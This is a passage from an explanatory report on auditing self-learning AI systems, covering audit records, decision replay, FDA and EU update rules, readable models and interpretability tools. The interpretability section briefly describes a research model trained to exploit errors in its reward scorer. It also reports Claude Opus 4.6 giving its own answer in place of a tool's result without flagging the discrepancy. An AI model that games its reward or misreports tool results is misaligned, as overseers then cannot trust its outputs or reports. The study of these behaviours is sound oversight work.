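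A self-learning system also needs checks after release. For the bank's loan model, an audit of the whole lifecycle might look like this:

| Stage | What the auditor examines | Record that proves it | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether staff use the scores as intended | Signed statement of uses and limits | A model built for ranking applicants sets interest rates |
| Data | Where the old loans came from and whom they leave out | Numbered copy of the data, with a datasheet | The data contain no recession |
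| Training | Whether the code and data on file produce the model in service | Code version, settings and checkpoint | The bank released a different model from the one it tested |
| Testing | Results on later loans and for separate groups | Test results, with pass marks set beforehand | A good average hides poor results for young applicants |
| Release | Who approved the model, and on what evidence | Name, date and reasons | A manager overrode a failed test |
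| Use | A sample of decisions, including those that staff changed | Log of inputs, outputs and final decisions | Staff accept every refusal without looking at it |
| Each update | The same tests on the new checkpoint | Comparison with the previous version, and its approval | New data made the model worse |
| Retirement | Whether the bank can still reproduce old decisions | Archived checkpoints and the software that runs them | The bank cannot answer a complaint about an old mortgage |

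A company can also have its organisation certified. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", including named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. A certificate is evidence that a company has these processes and follows them, so an auditor can expect to find the records in the table. It does not show whether a particular loan model is accurate.

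### The record for a system that learns in use

A frozen model needs one set of training records for each release. A system that learns every night produces a new version every night, so the bank has to record both the versions and the decisions. For each version, it must keep the data used in the update, the code and settings, the resulting checkpoint, the test results and the approver's name. For each decision, it must keep the version number, the inputs, the output, the cut-off in force and what the bank then did. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems.

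The bank has to save the inputs as the model received them. If the bank's software turns a missing income into a zero before scoring, the original application form may not be enough to reproduce the score. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of research software, includes the state of this data preparation in its list of things to record. Results can also depend on the computer, the time of day or other programs running alongside. Kroll and colleagues describe saving the entire environment as possible but "unwieldy".

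A bank could easily afford to store every nightly checkpoint. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so a year of checkpoints would fill 73 terabytes. Approval is harder, because nobody can study a new version every night. In practice the bank would have to approve most updates by a rule, such as accepting a checkpoint only if it does at least as well as the previous one on a fixed set of loans. The record should then name the person who chose the rule.

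Logs also need protection. Kroll and colleagues point out that a log is an ordinary file, which a person can rewrite to show events that never happened, so organisations often restrict access or send logs to a separate machine. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk, describes logs that combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that the public can check the logs' integrity.

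### Replaying a refusal

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *replay* as running or evaluating a decision again on the same recorded inputs. Replay differs from asking a model afterwards why it made a decision, because the model may make up a reason.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tried replay on real applications for home-equity credit. Han trained one model on 5,808 records and an updated one on 7,745, with the same code and the same five inputs. Both models approve applicants with a risk score below 0.45, refuse those at 0.55 or above, and refer the rest. Suppose that applicant 2270 complains six months after the old model refused her, when the bank has already switched to the new one. An examiner could proceed as follows:

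1. She finds the application in the log, with its five inputs, the version number, the score of 0.5580 and the refusal.
2. She loads that version with its cut-offs and enters the five inputs. The score is again 0.5580, a refusal. Han ran the old model ten times and got this result every time.
3. She enters the same inputs into the current version and gets 0.5488, a referral. If the bank had kept only this version, she could not have reproduced the refusal and might have blamed a clerk for it.
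4. She goes back to the old version and changes one input at a time to test the reasons the bank gave. Han made three such changes, and each brought the score below 0.55, as the stated reasons predicted.

The replay proves that the old version, given those inputs, refuses this applicant. It also shows that a shift of 0.0092 between versions was enough to change the outcome. The bank would not have seen this in its usual statistics, because the two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.7901 and 0.7899. Yet 23 of 1,937 test applicants got different decisions. All 23 had old scores within 0.0161 of a cut-off, so a bank could recheck such borderline cases whenever it updates its model.

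The examiner still does not know whether the inputs were true or whether 0.55 was a sensible cut-off. Her fourth step produced reasons, but Han's model is a simple formula that anyone can read. With a large network, the same step would show which inputs mattered for this applicant but not how the network combined them. The replay also does not show why the parameters had the values they had that day. If the model learned nightly, the examiner could replay the update too, starting from the previous checkpoint and that night's data. She might find that a batch of missed payments had raised the weight on debt, but she would still have to judge whether the model should have learned that from them.

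Replay is less dependable when a bank rents a language model from an outside provider. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The second release matched the first one's usual decision in every case, but agreement later fell to about 91%. Every changed decision was more cautious. Anthropic had also withdrawn the setting that limits randomness in the model's answers. Another hosted model, with that setting fixed and its release date specified, departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs, while a small model on a local computer never did. Han acknowledges that one departure is too few to estimate a rate, but it does show that exact replay is not guaranteed.

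*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a related problem at the social network X, where the language model Grok labels posts. X saves each label and uses it in later decisions, but an auditor who runs Grok again on the same post may get a different label. In such systems, the saved output is the only reliable evidence of what the model produced.

### What people found when they tried such audits

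Benbouzid and colleagues tested their lifecycle audit on two systems. One recommended settings for a safety component, and engineers chose from a ranked list. This system was close to market, but the auditors could not obtain the development data or all the models, because some were no longer accessible. The company had also not logged which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could check whether they were just taking the top suggestion. The auditors proposed logging the choices, or shuffling the list in trial runs to see whether engineers noticed.

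The other system was a robot that helps elderly patients with exercises and stops if its camera detects pain in the patient's face. It was still a research project, and its developers had not yet produced enough records of data and models for a full audit. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that some systems cannot be audited, and that auditing costs less when it starts early. They also found that auditors depend heavily on the audited organisation's specifications, and so may miss the same problems it does.

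Researchers lose records too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested commercial language models for fairness in several waves. During the first wave in September 2025, the software did not store the name of the model that answered. OpenAI's usage history no longer covers that period, so the only evidence of which model version answered is the code that requested it. In later waves, the researchers logged both the model they requested and the model that answered, and the two always matched.

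Measurements are often missing in public code as well. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, looking for those whose developers had shown some concern for privacy, fairness or similar principles. They found that these developers did not log the corresponding measurements. Banks and hospitals may do better, since regulators inspect them.

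Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Eighty-seven said that their organisation recorded information automatically, and 16 said that it had found problems in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, nearly always for the better, but 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded it. One had seen colleagues make "mass changes" to information so that it met their targets, then change it back after the audit. The percentages are rough, because the respondents came from an online recruitment service and mostly had five years' experience or less. Even so, the altered data are a more serious problem for this view than the missing details, because an auditor who would see a gap in a file may miss a false entry.

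### A complete file on a bad system

An organisation can keep perfect records of a useless system. Han ran a small language model, with its randomness turned off, on 32 of the credit applications. Repeated runs produced identical records in all 32 cases, the best possible score for reproducibility. But the model approved every applicant, including 12 whom the older credit model refused.

A record can also have every required field and still contain no information. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested an automatic check on a standard format for decision records. It rejected every record that lacked a required field, but it accepted one in which the claim, the rule and the limits of the decision were all blank. No such check can detect a false record. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from an EU database in which online platforms report why they restricted content or accounts.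 Eighteen of them had no written explanation of why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded this small sample, and Brandes checked it.

Defenders of auditing accept that good records do not guarantee a good system. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is fruitless to examine a policy's fairness until someone can establish which policy the organisation applied. Brandes asks that a record let its reader challenge the decision, whether or not the decision was right. Defenders also call for tests. A simple check of whether the model separated risky applicants from safe ones would have immediately exposed Han's system, which approved everyone.

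This reply is good for faults that somebody thought to test for, but less convincing when a company chooses its own tests and pass marks. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Outside auditors are more independent but often have less access. Aviation keeps strict records, yet two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Raji and colleagues mention the aircraft as a reminder that safety work is never finished, and warn that competing business interests can compromise standards.

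If a bank's loan model updates every night, the results of a thorough test apply to a version the bank has already replaced, as with Matthias's lifts. The bank can reduce this problem by testing faster or by letting the model change less often.

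## The view that learning after release should be restricted or approved in advance

If a bank can't thoroughly test a loan model that changes every night, it can stop the nightly changes. Matthias assumed that society would not give up machines that learn in use, but regulators in medicine and aviation have so far mostly kept them out. Some people who want to restrict learning would freeze every model until somebody has approved its replacement. Others would let a model change after release if a regulator had agreed beforehand which changes the maker could make and how it would test them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to restrict the type of model instead, so that decisions that seriously affect people's lives are made with models simple enough to read.

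### Freezing the model

China's medical regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), takes the strictest position. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the NMPA does not allow a medical device to learn while in use, and makers have to lock the algorithm so that identical inputs give identical results. They can still retrain the model and release a new version. The NMPA normally reviews the new version if the algorithm has changed. If just the training data have changed, the maker has to apply again only when performance differs significantly, in the statistical sense, from that of the last registered version.

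That threshold favours makers who run small tests. Suppose the registered version of a scanner's software finds 90% of tumours and a retrained version finds 86%. If the maker tries each version on 200 scans with tumours, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points, so the difference is not statistically significant and the change counts as minor. On 2,000 such scans per version, the same gap is highly significant. Unless the regulator also sets a minimum test size, a safer rule would require the maker to show that the new version is not worse by more than a stated margin.

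The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, but not learning in service. An airline could send flight data back to the manufacturer for retraining, but the guidance provides no way to approve a model that adjusts itself in flight.

Makers sometimes freeze models because the law provides no clear alternative. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in EU medical device law for approving or monitoring an algorithm that continues to learn. Any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment, so a maker may decide to freeze it.

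A frozen model has advantages for an auditor. Her test results still describe the system a month later, two hospitals with the same version get the same answers, and update opacity can arise only when the maker releases a new version. The main drawback is that the model ages, as the loan model frozen in 2009 did. Regulators may not notice this. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, points out that the US database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, because such a decline is not a reportable event. For this reason Ferrario and Hatherley reject a complete halt to updates. Most supporters of freezing would accept that, since they allow a model to be retrained and approved again, but patients are left with the old model if approval is slow.

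### Changes approved in advance: the American plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also began by approving only locked algorithms. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so makers generally have to apply again when they change it. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which follows a first final version from December 2024.

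The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without asking again, provided that it follows the plan's methods. FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional. A maker without one applies again for each significant change.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to raise the software's *sensitivity*, the share of misplaced tubes it finds, and make it work with more X-ray machines. The guidance uses letters as placeholders for the targets, so the figures and details in the last column below are invented.

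| Part of the plan | What the maker should set out | Feeding-tube software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, its target and frequency; whether staff or software will make it; whether every site gets the same version | Retrain yearly to raise sensitivity from 85% to at least 90%; add two makes of X-ray machine; staff release one version to all hospitals |
| Modification protocol: data | Where new data will come from, and how test data will stay separate from training data | X-rays from eight new hospitals, two of them used only for testing |
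| Modification protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what starts the process | All the weights, but not the network's design, after 5,000 new images |
| Modification protocol: evaluation | Tests and pass marks, including comparisons with the original and the latest version | Sensitivity of at least 90%; false alarms on no more than 12% of correctly placed tubes |
| Modification protocol: updates | How the maker will release the change, tell users and monitor the result | A notice with the new error rates, then monthly checks against radiologists' findings |
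| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | More false alarms could push urgent images down the queue |

Suppose the test hospitals supply 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones. The original version finds 340 of the misplaced tubes (85%) and raises false alarms on 200 of the other X-rays (10%). After the first retraining, the software finds 368 misplaced tubes (92%) but raises 260 false alarms (13%). It has passed on sensitivity and failed on false alarms, so the maker has to record the failure and keep the old version in service. The maker may run the test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, because a maker that could retry freely would eventually pass by luck.

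The following year's version finds 91% of misplaced tubes with 11% false alarms. It passes, and the maker releases it without a new application. If the maker then trained the same software to detect collapsed lungs, it would have to apply again, however accurate the result, because the plan did not mention them. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and could seize the product or seek a court order.

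The FDA's guidance also lists questions that a good plan should answer. One is whether the maker has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Another is whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and tell people if the new result would have made a meaningful difference to their care. Few records in the audits described earlier would allow such a rerun, because it requires keeping the old inputs.

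A plan could in principle cover a self-learning system. The guidance applies to "continuous learning", meaning automatic updates to the model, and to changes that differ from one hospital to another. The FDA says it will consider such plans, suggests that makers set boundaries on what automatic updates may do, and advises makers to consult its reviewers first. But it recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker cannot list in advance what the model will learn, though it can promise to retrain the model and meet a pass mark. The plan therefore gives some assurance about performance but doesn't make the new version's individual decisions any easier to predict or explain.

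Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 devices with machine learning that the FDA had cleared or authorised by June 2026, and describes devices on the market as generally locked. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined the years 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices were not using the plans, which they called a "missed opportunity". Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) found plans for three of the 27 AI devices authorised that month, or 11%, and described that as a slight increase.

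### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not ban learning after release. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness", so both frozen and self-learning systems fall under it. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for judging whether people are creditworthy. The bank's loan model would therefore be high-risk.

Only developers of systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Lending has a well-known *feedback loop* of this kind, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly treats young applicants as risky, the bank refuses them, and the data for the next update contain no young borrowers whose repayments could reveal the error. The bank could reduce the problem by lending to a small random sample of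 applicants just above its risk limit and giving their repayments extra weight in the next update.

Every high-risk system must also keep automatic logs that help people identify risks and significant changes. These logs must generally be kept for at least six months, which is short for a loan that may go bad after five years, although banking law may require longer. The Act also requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to follow a written plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

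The Act's most important rule for a changing system is that the provider must assess it again after a *substantial modification*. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

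Suppose the bank's documentation states that nightly updates may change the model's weights but not its inputs, and that the bank will reject any update that lowers accuracy below a set level for any age group. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. Adding customers' social media posts to the inputs would be an unplanned change, and would probably require a new assessment because the posts could affect accuracy and bias. Using the scores to choose tenants for the bank's flats would certainly require one, because that is a different purpose.

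This looks much like the American plan but differs greatly in who approves it. FDA staff read the American plan and can refuse it. For creditworthiness, as for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The bank would write its own limits and then certify that its updates stayed within them. A market authority could challenge this later, but nobody outside the bank would have to agree beforehand. Medical devices get closer scrutiny because most need an outside assessor under device law.

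Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that the Act requires providers to monitor and document changes that fall short of a substantial modification, but does not specify which of these changes a doctor should hear about.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems on the market before those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave an old model unchanged even when its performance has started to decline.

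### How small losses add up

Approving changes one at a time can let small permitted losses add up to a large one. Medical statisticians know this problem from drug trials and call it *bio-creep*. A company often only has to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the previous one, each can be slightly less effective than the last. Similarly, if a regulator let the feeding-tube software lose half a percentage point of sensitivity at each update, twenty approved updates could take it from 91% to 81%.

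Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem with simulated diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom the software correctly clears. They called an update acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened neither by more than five points. They compared several rules for approving updates, running each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

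| What the maker proposes | Never update | Compare with the original only | Compare with the latest version only | Compare with every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that trade one measure for the other and slowly get worse | 78.8% | 77.9% | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Models that get better and worse by turns | 69.7% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| The same model retrained on more and more data | 57.4% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
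| Models whose relative merits keep changing | 77.3% | Not tested | Not tested | 63.3% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Every proposal was acceptable when compared with the version before it. The rule that compared proposals only with the latest version approved about nine of them, and the software ended roughly seven points worse on both measures. A maker could produce such a series without intending harm, for instance by simplifying its product in stages to make it cheaper.

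Comparing each update with the original prevents that slide but allows a different one. In the second simulation, the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software was well ahead of the original, an update could make it much worse and still be approved because it beat the original. This rule approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, and quality rose and fell with the maker's proposals.

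The rule in the last column avoids both problems by comparing each proposal with every version already approved, from oldest to newest, and rejecting it at the first failure. If the test results are correct, no approved version can be more than five points below the best earlier one on either measure. But test results are sometimes wrong, and a maker that submits enough bad proposals will get one through by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore set an error budget that limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any stretch of fifteen rounds. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the stretch. With one proposal per round and the budget split evenly, each bad proposal would have about a 1.3% chance of getting through, compared with the usual 5% for a single test.

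They also designed a more generous version that adds to the budget whenever a new model proves better than the previous benchmark on every measure. They did not reward approval alone, because a maker could then collect rewards by switching back and forth between two models that were each acceptable compared with the other.

When updates are good, a cautious approval rule lowers performance by delaying them. In the third simulation, average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when every update was approved, 82.5% under the rule with the error budget, which took longer to accept improvements, and 57.4% with no updates. These results are the study's strongest evidence against a permanent freeze, but they overstate how much a freeze would harm a mature product, because the original model in this simulation had learned from very little data.

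The last row of the table is more worrying for advance approval. Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, so that a proposal could look better for a while and then turn out worse. The cautious rule ended fourteen points below never updating. Over the whole period the gap was smaller, with 68.7% for the rule and 71.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues advise makers to check that the ranking of models is reasonably constant before relying on it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, starts from this problem, because the earlier guarantee requires data from a population that stays the same, and makers often want to update precisely because the population has changed.

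The FDA's guidance protects against part of this. A maker has to compare each update with both the original and the latest version, so it could not lower the feeding-tube software's sensitivity from 85% to 75% in half-point steps. But suppose early updates raise sensitivity from 85% to 91%, and the plan then allows each update to be half a point worse than the one before. Twelve more updates could return the software to 85% without failing either comparison. In an appendix, the FDA asks how makers will compare an update with "previously validated versions" more generally. A maker that tested each update against all of them would catch this decline.

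Feng and colleagues concede that neither version of their error budget could limit errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement, and they leave the search for more efficient rules to later work. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the maker using an automatic rule in between. That is probably the best arrangement for a hospital device that changes monthly. But a system that changes every night would go through about 700 versions between reviews, and few hospitals see enough patients in a day to test each one.

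### Models simple enough to read

Rudin made her argument in a widely cited 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Companies often add a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that this explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant whom the bank refuses cannot tell whether her case is one of them.

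Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. She says that on structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or income, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between black boxes and readable models once researchers have prepared the data well. She expects this because many quite different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A milder alternative she offers would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task.

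Her best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial system that some US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues trained a program to find a short list of rules instead. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Both were right in only about two cases out of three, so their accuracy may be similar partly because the data contain little that a more complicated model could use.

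Rich Caruana of Microsoft made similar claims about medicine in a talk that Santos-Rodriguez, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *From Research to Certification with Data-Driven Medical Decision Support Systems*, summarise. He said that methods from the past ten years are fully readable and match black boxes on tables of data. One widely used type adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

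$$\text{risk score} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{blood pressure}) + \dots$$

Here $b$ is a constant and each $f$ is a curve that the computer learns from the data. A doctor can look at the curve for age, see where the risk rises, and correct the curve if it makes no medical sense.

Such corrections can protect patients. In Caruana's best-known case, from earlier work, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals gave those patients intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana said in the talk that readable models had revealed hidden problems in every dataset, and that people who act on models they cannot fully understand are almost certainly putting patients at higher risk. The half-dozen case studies he presented support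 the first claim better than the second, because finding a flaw in a dataset does not show how much harm a black-box model trained on it would cause.

Critics have answered Rudin and Caruana in two main ways. One is that the claim about accuracy does not extend far beyond tabular data. An X-ray consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything on its own. Rudin's group has, however, built image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks at identifying birds. But nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of a large language model. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel's case for reliable but unexplained systems is strongest where no readable alternative exists, and Rudin's rule would not forbid a black box there.

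People may also fail to make good use of a model they can read. In a 2021 experiment, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Volunteers who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The volunteers were not experts with hours to spend on an audit, so the result is more relevant to loan officers using a model than to examiners auditing one.

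The case for restricting learning after release is also weaker when people can read the model. If the bank's three-parameter model updated every night, an officer could trace any changed score to the weight that had moved, and a few lines of code could block any update that moved a weight too far. A bank could reasonably let such a model keep learning even if it would freeze a large network. The officer would still have to find out whether the weight had moved because borrowers had changed or because the data contained a mistake. To check X-ray software or a chat assistant in the same way, an auditor would first need a way to read the network.

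## The view that a model's internal workings can be read

*Interpretability* researchers are trying to develop ways to read a network's internal workings. Most people thought this was impossible for decades, according to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The argument that it is possible starts from the fact that an examiner can observe and alter a network more completely than any neuroscientist can a living brain. With white-box access, she can record every parameter and every *activation*, the number that each unit of the network produces for a particular input. She can also run the same input again with one activation changed and see how the output changes.

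Saved checkpoints give an examiner the same access to a system that keeps learning, and she can compare each night's version with the one before. She still needs a way to interpret the billions of numbers in each checkpoint, because she can learn little from reading them directly.

### Explanations that stay outside the model

Two older and widely used explanation tools, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), work from the model's scores and do not attempt to translate its internal workings. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real file. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the facts in her file. Each fact's share is the amount it changes the score when added to the others, averaged over every possible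 order of adding them.

Suppose the average applicant in the toy loan model spends 30% of her income on debt and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives $z = -1.4$. The applicant who spends 25% and has missed none gets $z = -2$. SHAP attributes −0.2 of the −0.6 difference to her debt and −0.4 to her payment record. In their general form, both tools need only black-box access.

Methods such as SHAP cannot show what happens between input and output. Suppose a large network infers an applicant's ethnic group from her first name and address, and lowers her score because of it. SHAP would attribute part of the reduction to her name and part to her address. An examiner might suspect the reason, but would have to look inside the network to find the inference.

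### Probes

A probe looks for one property that the examiner has chosen in advance, such as the applicant's ethnic group. She collects a few thousand applications for which she knows the right answer, runs them through the network and records the activations at one *layer*, a stage of the network's calculation. She then fits a formula of the same kind as the toy loan model:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

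Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list with one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. To get $w \cdot h$, she multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The output $p$ is the probe's estimate of the chance that the applicant belongs to the group.

A real layer has thousands of activations, but three are enough to show the calculation. If $w = (1.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.9)$ and $b = -1$, an applicant with activations $h = (0.5,\ -1,\ 2)$ gets a score of $0.6 - 0.4 + 1.8 - 1 = 1$, which the probe converts to a 73% chance. The examiner then tests the probe on applications she left out of the fitting.

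If a probe accurately predicts ethnic group from a layer's activations on examples it wasn't trained on, the layer contains that information in a form that a simple formula can extract. The network may still not use it. A probe also can't find a property that nobody thought to look for, or one that the examiner has no labelled examples of.

### Features and attribution graphs

One way to look for unexpected properties is to check what activates each unit. Early researchers who tried this found single units that seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than units spreads each concept over many units, so that different concepts share units.

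A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo the overlap. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large stock of fixed patterns, called *features*, using only a few at a time:

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{minimise} \quad \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern of activations, the non-negative number $f_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present, and $c$ is a constant. The first term to be minimised penalises inaccurate copies of the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Training needs a large collection of activations but no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and names the feature, for example "recipes with chocolate".

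The copy is imperfect, and the loss can be large. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (July 2024) estimated that when researchers replace a language model's real activations at one layer with the copy, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The features evidently leave out some of what the network has learned.

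Sparse autoencoders also tend to miss concepts that were rare in the text used to train them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model that other researchers had deliberately taught to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had features for some of the resulting habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

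Neural networks may be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that the evidence for superposition was misread and that most units in modern networks have their own interpretable function. From preliminary checks of a language model called Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main function and 7% have two related ones, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of units interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity is ignored and what counts as a single function. Even if the percentages are right, a list of what each unit does is only a start, because an output depends on how thousands of units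 combine.

*Attribution graphs* address that problem for one output at a time. The examiner supplies a prompt, the model's answer and a set of features. For each feature, a program estimates how much the answer would change if the feature were slightly stronger, and multiplies this by the feature's actual strength. It does the same for the effect of earlier features on later ones. It then drops the weak links and draws the rest as a diagram from the words of the prompt to the answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is difficult with features from a sparse autoencoder, because each feature usually combines many units and each unit responds to its input in its own nonlinear way. The full diagram can therefore become too large to read.

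Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to explain why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. They gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The model had apparently computed the sum before using the tool, and its own result outweighed the tool's.

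### Turning activity into sentences

Reading features and graphs takes time and skill, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models that both start as copies of the one under study. One turns a list of activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an account for general readers, gives the reason for the second model. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers cannot mark a description right or wrong. They count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training therefore minimises the average of

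$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the list of activations rebuilt from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by another version of Claude, because without this step some runs produced garbled text. After it, the rebuilt activations typically captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the real ones, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The two models could in principle have scored well by using a code that people couldn't read, so the researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

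The method takes a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips. The finished tool generates about 500 *tokens* (words or parts of words) for every token it examines, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

Tools that need less computation give cruder readings. The *Jacobian lens*, for example, uses a single linear formula at each layer to pick out the concepts a model is representing there. Researchers build the formula by averaging measurements of how small changes in the activations carry through the network. Some of those measurements are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor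 readings.

### Comparing two checkpoints

*Model diffing* looks for what changed inside a model between two checkpoints. Subtracting one set of parameters from the other shows how far each number moved, but seldom what the movement means. A more useful method is to run the same $N$ inputs through both versions, record the activations at the same layer and average the differences:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{old}}(x_i) \big)$$

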